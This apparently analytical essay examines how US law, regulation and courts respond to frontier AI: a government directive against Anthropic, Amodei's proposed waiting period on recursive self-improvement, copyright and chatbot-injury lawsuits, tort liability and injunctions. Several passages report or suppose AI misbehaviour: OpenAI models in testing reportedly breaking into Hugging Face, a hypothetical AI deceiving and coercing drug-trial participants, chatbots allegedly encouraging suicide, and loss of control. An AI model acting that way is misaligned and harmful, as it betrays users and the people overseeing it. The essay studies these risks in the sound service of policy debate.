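The directive was also imprecise. Officials wanted to keep two models away from foreigners, but they also took Fable 5 away from Americans. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If, as Anthropic claimed, other companies' models had the same capabilities, anyone determined to misuse them could have switched to one of those models. Officials might have discovered both problems with a few weeks of consultation.

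Security directives can also be abused for political ends. The June directive came only months after the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). The company had refused to supply a model without safeguards against its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Concern about cyberattacks is a plausible explanation for the directive, and this history does not prove retaliation. But outsiders cannot easily tell a sincere security order from a punitive one when officials do not have to give detailed reasons.

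Slow procedures don't guarantee good rules either. They give companies more time to lobby, and the EU used its procedures to postpone untested duties. Officials can at least withdraw a quick order quickly. The June directive lasted less than three weeks, whereas Congress took decades to correct its ban on food additives.

Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A statute could let an agency suspend a model at once but require the agency to publish its evidence within, say, two weeks, with a hearing soon afterwards. That would keep most of the speed, though Congress would have to pass the statute first.

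### Drafting laws that keep up

Legislators have several ways to make a statute less likely to fall behind.

The most common remedy for slow legislation is to delegate rulemaking to an agency. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, would have given oversight to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $300 million over three years. Delegation helps only if the agency is faster than the legislature, and US agencies have become slow themselves. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court also ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress would therefore have to spell out what the agency may do, which requires some of the foresight that delegation is supposed to make unnecessary. An administration that dislikes a law can also leave the agency's powers unused.

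An adjustable threshold is a narrower form of delegation. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it, and the Commission can change that number without a new act. California's SB 53 uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations and is more cautious about delegation. A state department recommends updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Both methods can correct a number that has become too high or too low, but they don't help if training compute stops being a good measure of danger, which was one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047. Changing the threshold may also make it hard for companies to plan, since a model that takes a year to develop could fall under new duties before its release.

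Sunset clauses force legislators to reconsider a law by setting a date when it expires. In the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, both the audit requirements and the freeze on state laws would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. Rules that no longer made sense because AI had changed would not stay in force for decades, but useful rules would expire too. After three years, opponents could end the audits by preventing a vote on renewal, without needing a majority for repeal, and Congress often fails to hold votes. States could then step in because the freeze would expire at the same time, but they would need time to pass their own laws.

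Requiring a license before release is the most direct answer to the claim that law cannot keep pace with AI. Nobody could release a frontier model until a regulator had approved it, so the regulator would not have to catch up with a product already in use. A slow review would delay the developer rather than expose the public to an unapproved model.

This is also why many people in the industry dislike it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, called an earlier version of Amodei's proposal a "DMV for AI", after the US offices where drivers wait in line for their licenses. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he expects models to wait in a similar queue while China moves ahead, and notes that US regulators can take years to approve a new drug or aircraft. Congress could make approval automatic after a deadline,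 but an agency with too few testers would then approve models it had barely examined.

A license also offers little protection if the tests behind it are poor. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They fear that companies would continue much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reported. A license required only for release would not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, because those models were still in testing.

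### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei tries to deal with that gap. The legislation he outlines would apply only to frontier companies, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary, lists its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release.
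- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, on the model of bank supervision.
- A new model much more capable than its predecessors could not help improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
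- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. An agency would set those levels, for which Amodei gives no figures.

He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. This is close to Trahan's revised bill and far from the three-year freeze in the June draft.

The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to create better models, which then do the same. AI companies already use their models for parts of this work, such as writing code to filter training data. In the most extreme case, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. Amodei thinks that this may soon become possible and that no company should do it. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod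 in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it affected the next one.

The wait would delay research by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using older models. Suppose that research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. The work researchers did with the old model during a wait of *W* days would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new one, so the wait would delay them by *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days. If the new model made research 25 percent faster, a 90-day wait would cause a delay of 18 days. The delay would be 45 days if the new model doubled the speed, and 81 days if it made research ten times as fast. This calculation is simplified, but it supports the comparison with a control rod. The rule would do little while AI contributed little to research, and would slow research more as AI contributed more, without legislators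 having to update it.

The wording would still be a problem, because a company might release a series of slightly better models, none of which was "much more capable" than the last. The exemption for safety work would also need policing, because a method that makes a model easier to supervise can also make it more useful. Only someone inside the company could check how its researchers were using a model, so the waiting period depends heavily on the embedded evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have so far not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that risk reports will constrain anyone who wants to get around them. He notes that, for SB 53, Anthropic wrote a compliance document separate from its main safety policy.

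Anthropic has begun its own experiment with a 14-day wait, which the mathematician Olle Häggström finds absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that the policy would gain only 6 × 14 = 84 days, even if all progress ceased during each wait and people could no longer stop AI only after six more generations of models. On the same generous assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop whether or not its competitors do. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, also considers the longer waits too short, and told TechCrunch that the proposal would let companies get "dangerously close to the line".

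Other critics object to the power it would give the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. Like Dickinson, he expects large companies to shape the rules. The June directive lends some support to his worry about officials. Amodei would presumably answer that a statute with clear procedures is safer than the powers the government already used against his company.

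Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to the September essay, questioned whether Anthropic should have so much influence over the rules. Karpf agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but observed that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. The November essay partly meets this objection because it calls for binding law instead of relying on companies to regulate themselves.

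Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will push for them. He said the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft from October that would have preempted certain state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. The Tom's Hardware headline *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* puts the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damages. Amodei has since promised to make the new proposals one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that someone write them into a strong bill and see whether Anthropic supports it.

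No such bill was before Congress at the start of December. The closest may be Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. According to Lau and colleagues, it would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, but the changes they list do not include a waiting period.

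## Lawsuits for damages: how long they take and what they deter

While Congress debates new statutes, people who believe an AI company has injured them can already sue. The table shows the usual stages of a US civil case, using the suit that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft for training models on its articles. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a list of filings with the company's commentary. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) gives the possible trial date.

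| Stage | What happens | The *Times* case |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The plaintiff sets out what the defendant did and asks for a remedy | December 27, 2023 |
| Motion to dismiss | The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law | OpenAI's motion in February 2024, opinion in April 2025 |
| Discovery | Each side has to hand over evidence | Disputes continued into July 2026 |
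| Summary judgment | The judge decides whatever does not depend on disputed facts | Motions in September 2026, no ruling by late November |
| Trial | A jury or judge decides the disputed facts | Possibly 2027 |
| Appeal | A higher court reviews the legal rulings | After a final judgment |

### Where the time goes

By May 2026, copyright owners had filed 105 suits against AI companies, according to a count that Wilf-Townsend cites. Some were stuck on which court had the power to hear them. In others, judges had put off the main legal questions until the parties had gathered more facts.

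In the *Times* case, the motion to dismiss alone took more than a year. Judge Sidney Stein narrowed the suit but let the main copyright claims go forward, according to WBHM's *Judge allows ‘New York Times’ copyright case against OpenAI to go forward*. A judge at this stage looks only at what the complaint alleges, so after fifteen months the court had not yet weighed any evidence about whether the training was legal. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how a dozen similar cases joined it in Stein's court in April 2025. Combining cases saves courts from repeating work, but it also gives each dispute more parties.

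Discovery took longer still. OpenAI says the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations and later 20 million, which the company had to provide after losing an appeal to Stein. In March 2026 a magistrate judge also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from its models and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). CNA's *New York Times-led group asks court to sanction OpenAI* reported that in July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly lying about whether it could search its own data. OpenAI in turn accuses the *Times* of secretly deleting evidence of how much the newspaper used OpenAI's models.

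Allison Burroughs, a federal judge in Massachusetts, agreed at a conference that technology was outpacing the law, according to AdExchanger's *AI Is Moving Fast. The Law, Not So Much*. She blames part of the widening gap on the quantity of data. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users creates far more potential evidence than most products do.

Some of the delay was voluntary. In March 2026, Hurst, Van Nest and Nelson (2026), lawyers for Microsoft, OpenAI and the plaintiffs, jointly asked for three more weeks to finish the summary judgment briefs. Stein agreed but set no hearing date (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit*, 2026). The publishers had until October 9 under the new schedule to oppose the motions, and they filed their brief on October 23 (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*,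 2026).

The main question before Stein is whether training is fair use, an exception that lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI argues that training transforms the articles into something new. The publishers call it unlicensed copying that creates competing products. On November 6, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, including authors, librarians, film stars and former members of Congress. He had still not ruled, almost three years into the case, when twelve Democratic members of Congress wrote to the Justice Department later that month to ask why it had taken OpenAI's side, according to Boursorama's *Des députés démocrates examinent le dossier déposé par le ministère*.

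An appeal could add years. In 2020, Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' material. The appeals court ruled against ROSS on September 29, 2026. Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026) describes the ruling as apparently the first federal appellate decision on AI training. If the *Times* case takes as long, its appeal will end around 2030.

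Some AI cases move faster. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use ten months later. The two cases raised similar questions under the same statute. *Bartz* had fewer parties and claims, which explains some of the difference in speed, but a judge's willingness to keep a case moving also matters.

### Does delay favor the industry?

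Wilf-Townsend's argument that delay makes judges reluctant to rule against the industry has four steps:

1. Courts take years to answer new legal questions about AI.
2. Meanwhile, companies invest and customers come to depend on the technology.
3. Where the law could reasonably go either way, judges avoid rulings that would do great economic damage.
4. Therefore, delay makes it more likely that courts will approve what the industry is already doing.

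The *Times* case supports the first step. For the second, Wilf-Townsend compares Anthropic's revenue growth with the pace of the case's docket. The company's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion in the first three months of 2026. In the first months of that year, the *Times* case went from docket entry 1,082, a request for outputs from Microsoft's Copilot, to entry 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition. He also calculates that the planned 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would rank as the world's 25th largest economy, just behind Sweden's.

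The third step is harder to test, since judges rarely say that they ruled for a company because it was too big to rule against. But they are certainly told how much is at stake. In September the Justice Department told Stein that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" and that a ruling for the *Times* would hinder American prosperity, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026).

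The potential damages are also very large. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. US law allows $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 10.8 million works, the total would range from $8.1 billion to $1.62 trillion. The statute counts all the parts of a compilation as one work. A court that treated each issue of a newspaper as a compilation would therefore arrive at a much smaller figure, but a judge still has some reason to be nervous.

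The rulings so far fit Wilf-Townsend's argument but do not prove it. ROSS lost, but ruling against it endangered nobody's investment, because it was a small company that had already closed and, as the appeals court noted, its tool could not generate new text, unlike a chatbot. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had no meaningful evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that such copying will often be illegal and that companies will generally need to pay for it, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). A judge who was afraid to upset the industry would probably not have added that. Judges may also have approved of training because they found the legal arguments convincing.

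The choice is also less stark than the argument suggests, because a court could find training unlawful without shutting the industry down. It could award damages and leave the companies to buy licenses, as OpenAI has already done with more than 20 publications. This would be expensive, but large investments would also help the companies afford it.

Wilf-Townsend adds the qualification that delay can also restrain the use of AI. A hospital that doesn't know whether it would be liable for an AI tool's mistakes may sensibly decide not to use one until the courts have settled the matter. But AI developers train ever larger models while they wait, so delay is unlikely to restrain frontier research.

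Besides clearer liability, more agency rulemaking and quicker procedures, he suggests that legislators consider independent auditors and safe harbors, which protect a company from suit if it takes specified precautions. Without waiting for legislation, judges could give more weight to deciding quickly and less to collecting every relevant fact. The pace of *Bartz* suggests that this is realistic. Safe harbors would give companies certainty sooner, but a company that had taken all the specified precautions would have less reason to look for dangers they don't address.

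Wilf-Townsend tends to hope that courts will find training to be fair use, but he objects that they may reach this result because they waited too long to consider any other.

### What *Bartz* changed

The $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* is the best evidence that lawsuits can cost AI companies a significant amount of money. Judge Alsup ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train on books and to scan printed books it had bought. But the company had also downloaded books from pirate websites and kept them in a permanent library, even after deciding not to train on some of them. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains that Alsup treated this library as a separate use, which fair use did not excuse. Anthropic settled before a trial over the pirated copies, and the court gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

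The settlement comes to about $3,000 per book, far more than the price of a copy, so any developer can see that obtaining books lawfully is cheaper. This lesson did not depend on an appeal, but it is narrow because it concerns piracy, not training. The $1.5 billion total equaled about two months of Anthropic's revenue at the rate it was earning at the end of 2025, and less than one month's at its spring 2026 rate. The agreement covers only conduct up to August 25, 2025, and does not cover what the models produce, so authors can still sue over later copying and over outputs.

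### Injuries blamed on chatbots

Another group of lawsuits concerns deaths and injuries that families blame on chatbots. Megan Garcia brought one of the first in October 2024 against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users talk to invented characters. She alleged that its chatbots contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the Constitution. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

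The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Liability remained unresolved more than fifteen months later, on December 1, 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families with similar claims in San Francisco as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

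Many more suits have followed. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss one brought for the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. A related suit for the mother's estate had joined a dozen others in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports that survivors of the shooting filed another 30 suits in September, alleging that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October. Many of their accusations resembled those that Meta had settled in August over its social media products, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

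The companies changed their products long before any of these cases reached a verdict. Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers within months of Garcia's suit, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it added parental controls about a month later.

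The lawsuits probably weren't the only reason the companies made changes. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from several chatbot companies, and in October California passed a law on companion chatbots. Bad publicity would have hurt the companies even if nobody had sued. Still, both companies acted soon after suits that described specific failures, and some of their changes addressed those failures directly.

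None of these changes restrained the underlying research. Character.AI gave up some of its youngest customers, and OpenAI gave parents more control, but neither had to train less capable models. Injury lawsuits work better against dangers that arise when people use a product, because a plaintiff must connect a particular design to a particular injury.

### Deterrence before a verdict

A court may take six years to decide who pays for an accident, but a company that expects it would lose such a case has a reason to prevent the accident now. Settlements deter in the same way, but they leave the law unclear for everyone else. In *Garcia*, for example, the parties settled before an appeals court could decide whether a chatbot is a product.

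Delay weakens this incentive without removing it. If a company can earn 10 percent a year on its money, a $1 billion payment due in six years is equivalent to paying about $560 million today. The chance that injured people never sue, or cannot prove what caused their injury, reduces the expected cost further. But $560 million is still worth avoiding, and defending a lawsuit costs money from the first day. ROSS stopped operating in early 2021, more than five years before the appeals court ruled, and blamed the lawsuit. A larger company could have kept operating, so the cost of litigation restrains start-ups far more than it restrains frontier companies.

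### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

A company cannot pay more than it has. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that this makes companies too careless about very large harms, even if courts work perfectly.

Suppose a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. A developer with $100 billion in assets can lose at most that amount in court, so its expected loss is 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. The public bears the other $9 billion of expected harm.

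Suppose the developer could halve the risk by spending $3 billion on safety. This would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, so it would be worth doing. But it would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $500 million, so a company that cared only about money would refuse. A quicker court would not change this, because the company would still be too small to pay for all the harm.

The gap is wider for smaller companies. A developer with $10 billion in assets would face an expected loss of only $100 million from the same model. This gives companies a reason to move their most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets, although courts sometimes make the parent company pay.

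### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to close this gap. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that developers should be strictly liable for harm from especially dangerous AI, meaning they would pay even if they had been careful. He would add punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the plaintiff's loss, and require developers to carry liability insurance.

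Weil would apply punitive damages to smaller accidents that might have been catastrophes. In one example, an AI system has trouble recruiting people for a trial of a risky drug, so it deceives or coerces them into taking part. The participants could sue for their medical costs. But the accident would also show that the developer had released a system that would deceive and coerce people, and that might have done something far worse. Weil would make the developer pay for that risk after the smaller accident, because after a catastrophe the developer might be unable to pay, or there might be no court left to make it pay.

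Suppose that the model in the earlier example also has a 50 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident of this revealing kind before any catastrophe. To make the developer face the missing $9 billion, a court would have to award $18 billion in punitive damages after that accident, since half of $18 billion is $9 billion. A company with $100 billion could pay that. But if the chance of a warning accident were only 5 percent, the award would have to be $180 billion, more than the company has. The method therefore works only if dangerous models are fairly likely to cause a warning accident before a catastrophe.

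Insurance could also narrow the gap. If the developer had to buy $400 billion of coverage, injured people could recover up to $500 billion, and a fair premium would cost the developer about $4 billion. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's safety work and charge less for a safer model. Weil proposes requiring more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities.

The US Constitution is a serious obstacle to the punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the plaintiff's compensation would be lawful. An $18 billion award would be 180 times compensation of $100 million. An award of nine times compensation would be $900 million, which would add only $450 million to the developer's expected costs and close 5 percent of the gap. Weil's supporters can point to *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the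 Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it ruled that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and almost everyone at risk in a near-catastrophe would be outside it.

Many states also allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Legislatures could change this rule, but the proposal would then depend on legislation, the slow process that lawsuits were supposed to avoid.

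Another objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. The 1 percent in the example is invented, and a jury would have to choose a real figure with little evidence, so awards might vary widely. But regulators have to make similar guesses when they decide which models to allow, and even a rough estimate may be better than ordinary damages, which treat the risk of any harm beyond the company's assets as zero. Regulators can, however, employ specialists and revise their estimates, while a jury decides only once.

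Insurers would face the same uncertainty, and their own assets are limited. To close the whole gap in the example, the developer would need $900 billion of coverage, close to the combined capital of all US property and casualty insurers. If they refused to sell it, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban on the model. Some people would welcome that because they think nobody should release a product whose risks no insurer will accept. For nuclear power, Congress instead passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires reactor operators to carry insurance but limits their total liability, now about $16 billion per accident. A similar limit for AI would bring back most of the gap that Weil wants to close.

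### Harm that leaves nobody to sue

Damages also require that, after the harm, someone is alive to sue, a court can hear the case, and the defendant is within the court's power. If an AI system killed everyone, or gave a small group enough power to ignore the courts, the developer would pay nothing, whatever its assets or insurance. The law of damages therefore gives developers no additional reason to avoid these outcomes. A developer's executives would already have a personal reason to avoid extinction, but they might underestimate the danger or expect a competitor to take the same risk anyway.

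Weil's punitive damages can address these risks only through accidents that happen first, so the speed of the courts matters here too. If an accident in 2026 revealed such a risk and led to a case as slow as the one against ROSS, the final ruling would come in 2032. A developer that expected to pay might become more careful long before then, but one that expected to build superintelligence by 2030 would have much less reason to worry about damages awarded in 2032.

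## Court orders that halt research

Unlike damages, a preliminary injunction can prevent harm before a court has decided the case. The usual test in US federal courts comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a Supreme Court case about Navy sonar and whales. As the D.C. Circuit's *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2011), a ruling by a federal appeals court in Washington, explains, the plaintiff has to establish four things:

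- The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
- Without the order, the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm, such as an injury that money could not make good.
- The hardship to the plaintiff without the order outweighs the hardship the order would cause others.
- The order is in the public interest.

Judges disagree about whether a strong showing on one point can make up for a weak one on another. If it can, a plaintiff with a doubtful legal claim might still obtain an order when the potential harm is catastrophic. The D.C. Circuit suspected that *Winter* had ruled out this trade-off, but noted that other appeals courts still allowed it. One was the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where most leading US AI developers have their headquarters. Even there, a plaintiff must now show more than a possibility of irreparable harm.

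| Case | Suit filed | First order | What the order stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Progressive* | March 1979 | March 9, 1979 | A magazine article on the hydrogen bomb |
| *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* | September 1983 | May 1984 | An outdoor test of engineered bacteria |
| *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* | March 2008 | None | Nothing; the target was the Large Hadron Collider |
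| *Sherley v. Sebelius* | August 2009 | August 23, 2010 | US funding of embryonic stem cell research |
| *Anthropic v. US Department of War* | March 2026 | March 26, 2026 | Government sanctions against Anthropic |

Judges acted within weeks in *Progressive* and *Anthropic*. The plaintiffs in *Heckler* waited eight months, and those in *Sherley* waited a year because the judge at first dismissed their suit.

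### Engineered bacteria and stem cells

In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, approved an experiment in which two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, would apply genetically altered bacteria to potato plants to protect them from frost. It would have been the first NIH-approved release of engineered organisms to go ahead outdoors. Judge John Sirica of the US District Court for the District of Columbia stopped the experiment about a week before it was due to start, in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984).

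Sirica said he was not competent to judge whether the bacteria were dangerous. He asked only whether NIH had obeyed the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before they make them. NIH's scientific advisers had backed the experiment 19 to 0. But the D.C. Circuit said in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) that the record contained only one sentence on whether the bacteria might spread. The court kept the order against the university in force until NIH completed a proper assessment, but lifted Sirica's broader ban on approving other releases.

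The Berkeley scientists ran their test in April 1987. The injunction caused only part of the delay, because the Environmental Protection Agency had begun to regulate such tests and local residents had opposed them. Opponents of biological research found it harder to win once agencies had completed the required paperwork. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1989), for example, a court found that NIH did not need a new environmental impact statement for its revised DNA guidelines. A judge can use the environmental statute to make an agency consider a risk, but not to make it refuse permission. The Supreme Court has weakened the statute since *Heckler*, most recently in 2025, when it told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental reviews.

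Since 1996, Congress has barred federal funding for research in which scientists destroy human embryos. Deriving embryonic stem cells destroys an embryo, but the cells can then multiply indefinitely, and NIH funded work on cells that already existed. In *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2010), Chief Judge Royce Lamberth of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that deriving the cells and later working with them were parts of the same research, so NIH could fund neither.

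The government asked Lamberth to suspend his order while it appealed. He refused, writing in *Denial of stay of preliminary injunction* that a suspension "would flout the will of Congress". The appeals court suspended the order on September 9, 17 days after he issued it, and overturned it the following April. It found the spending ban ambiguous and deferred to NIH's reading. *Loper Bright* ended that kind of deference in 2024, so a similar order might now last longer. Lamberth's order applied only to federal money, so laboratories with other funding could continue.

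### The hydrogen bomb article

*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) is unusual because the government was the plaintiff. The Atomic Energy Act restricts the disclosure of nuclear weapons data and lets the government ask a court to prevent it. The government did so when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. After hearing both sides, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily barred publication on March 9, then replaced that order with a preliminary injunction on March 28.

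The injunction worked for about six months. Other newspapers then published the secret information, and the government gave up, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The magazine ran its article in November. Warren could bind the magazine and its staff, but not others who had worked out the same physics. An order against one AI company would have a similar weakness if its competitors already knew the same methods. Those competitors would still need enough computing power to use them, whereas a newspaper needed only a printing press.

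### Anthropic's injunction against the government

A quick court order can also protect a developer from the government. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors not to do business with it. Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the ban could cost it billions in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Judge Rita Lin granted an injunction 27 days after the two directives.

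She found that Anthropic had met all four parts of the test, according to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic* (2026). She wrote that the government's stated reasons were probably a pretext for "unlawful retaliation", Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Her order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a case in the federal trial court for northern California, blocked both directives but left the department free to buy its AI elsewhere. She delayed the order's effect for seven days so that the government could appeal. The Justice Department gave notice of appeal on April 2, and a related case was pending in Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026).

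If a future regulator ordered a company to stop a training run, the company could ask for the same kind of injunction. A judge might lift the halt within a month, well before anyone had established whether the run was dangerous. Congress could make this less likely by limiting judicial review, as it did for export controls, but developers would have less protection against an abusive order.

### What the successful suits had in common

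In *Heckler*, *Sherley* and *Anthropic*, the plaintiffs challenged something the government had done and identified a specific law it had probably broken, so the judges did not have to decide how dangerous the technology was. In *Progressive*, the government could sue without an official act to challenge because Congress had given it a statute to enforce.

Private plaintiffs also need standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The plaintiffs in *Sherley* originally included an adoption agency, a Christian medical association and the embryos themselves, none of whom had standing. The case survived because two scientists who worked only with adult stem cells competed with embryonic stem cell researchers for NIH grants and might lose funding to them. A moral objection to the research was not enough to sue.

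Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued to halt the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed their suit in September 2008 because US courts had no jurisdiction over the collider, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*. CERN, the European physics laboratory, had sent the first beam around the collider 16 days earlier. In a brief for a group of physicists, the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) pointed out that the United States had contributed only 10 percent of the project's funds, so withdrawing that money would not halt it.

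In August 2010 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It found that Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and that the US government did not control the collider (Symmetry, *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court*, 2010). By then the collider was running at half its full energy.

### Who can sue over a risk to everyone?

The US government had made a stranger argument in the collider case. According to Ashley Tan, it argued that Sancho's injury was not personal to him because the collider would have to destroy the whole world to affect him. If judges accepted this, people could sue over a threat to their town but not over a threat to all of humanity. The Supreme Court has generally been less strict. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), it accepted that a widely shared injury can support a lawsuit if it is concrete, as death certainly is.

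A low probability of harm is a bigger obstacle to standing. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group with nearly half a million members challenge a rule that might give each of them a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer. On those figures, two or three members could expect to fall ill. But in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to assume that forestry rules would harm someone merely because the Sierra Club had 700,000 members. Mank (2010) reads this as rejecting standing based on probability, and prefers to ask whether a plaintiff faces a "realistic threat".

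Adding up the risk to each member works even less well for extinction. If a technology had a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths in a group of half a million would again be two or three, but the chance that it killed none of them would be 99.9995 percent. However large the group, harm to even one member would be unlikely.

### How should a judge weigh a small chance of catastrophe?

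In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson considered what a judge should do with a case like the collider suit. One method is to multiply the harm by its probability. A one in a billion chance of killing eight billion people equals eight expected deaths, which might be enough to justify stopping an experiment. But then anyone who could invent a frightening story with a tiny probability could stop almost anything. The ordinary test requires the plaintiff to show that irreparable harm is likely, so a plaintiff who showed a 1 percent chance of extinction would lose, even though that amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

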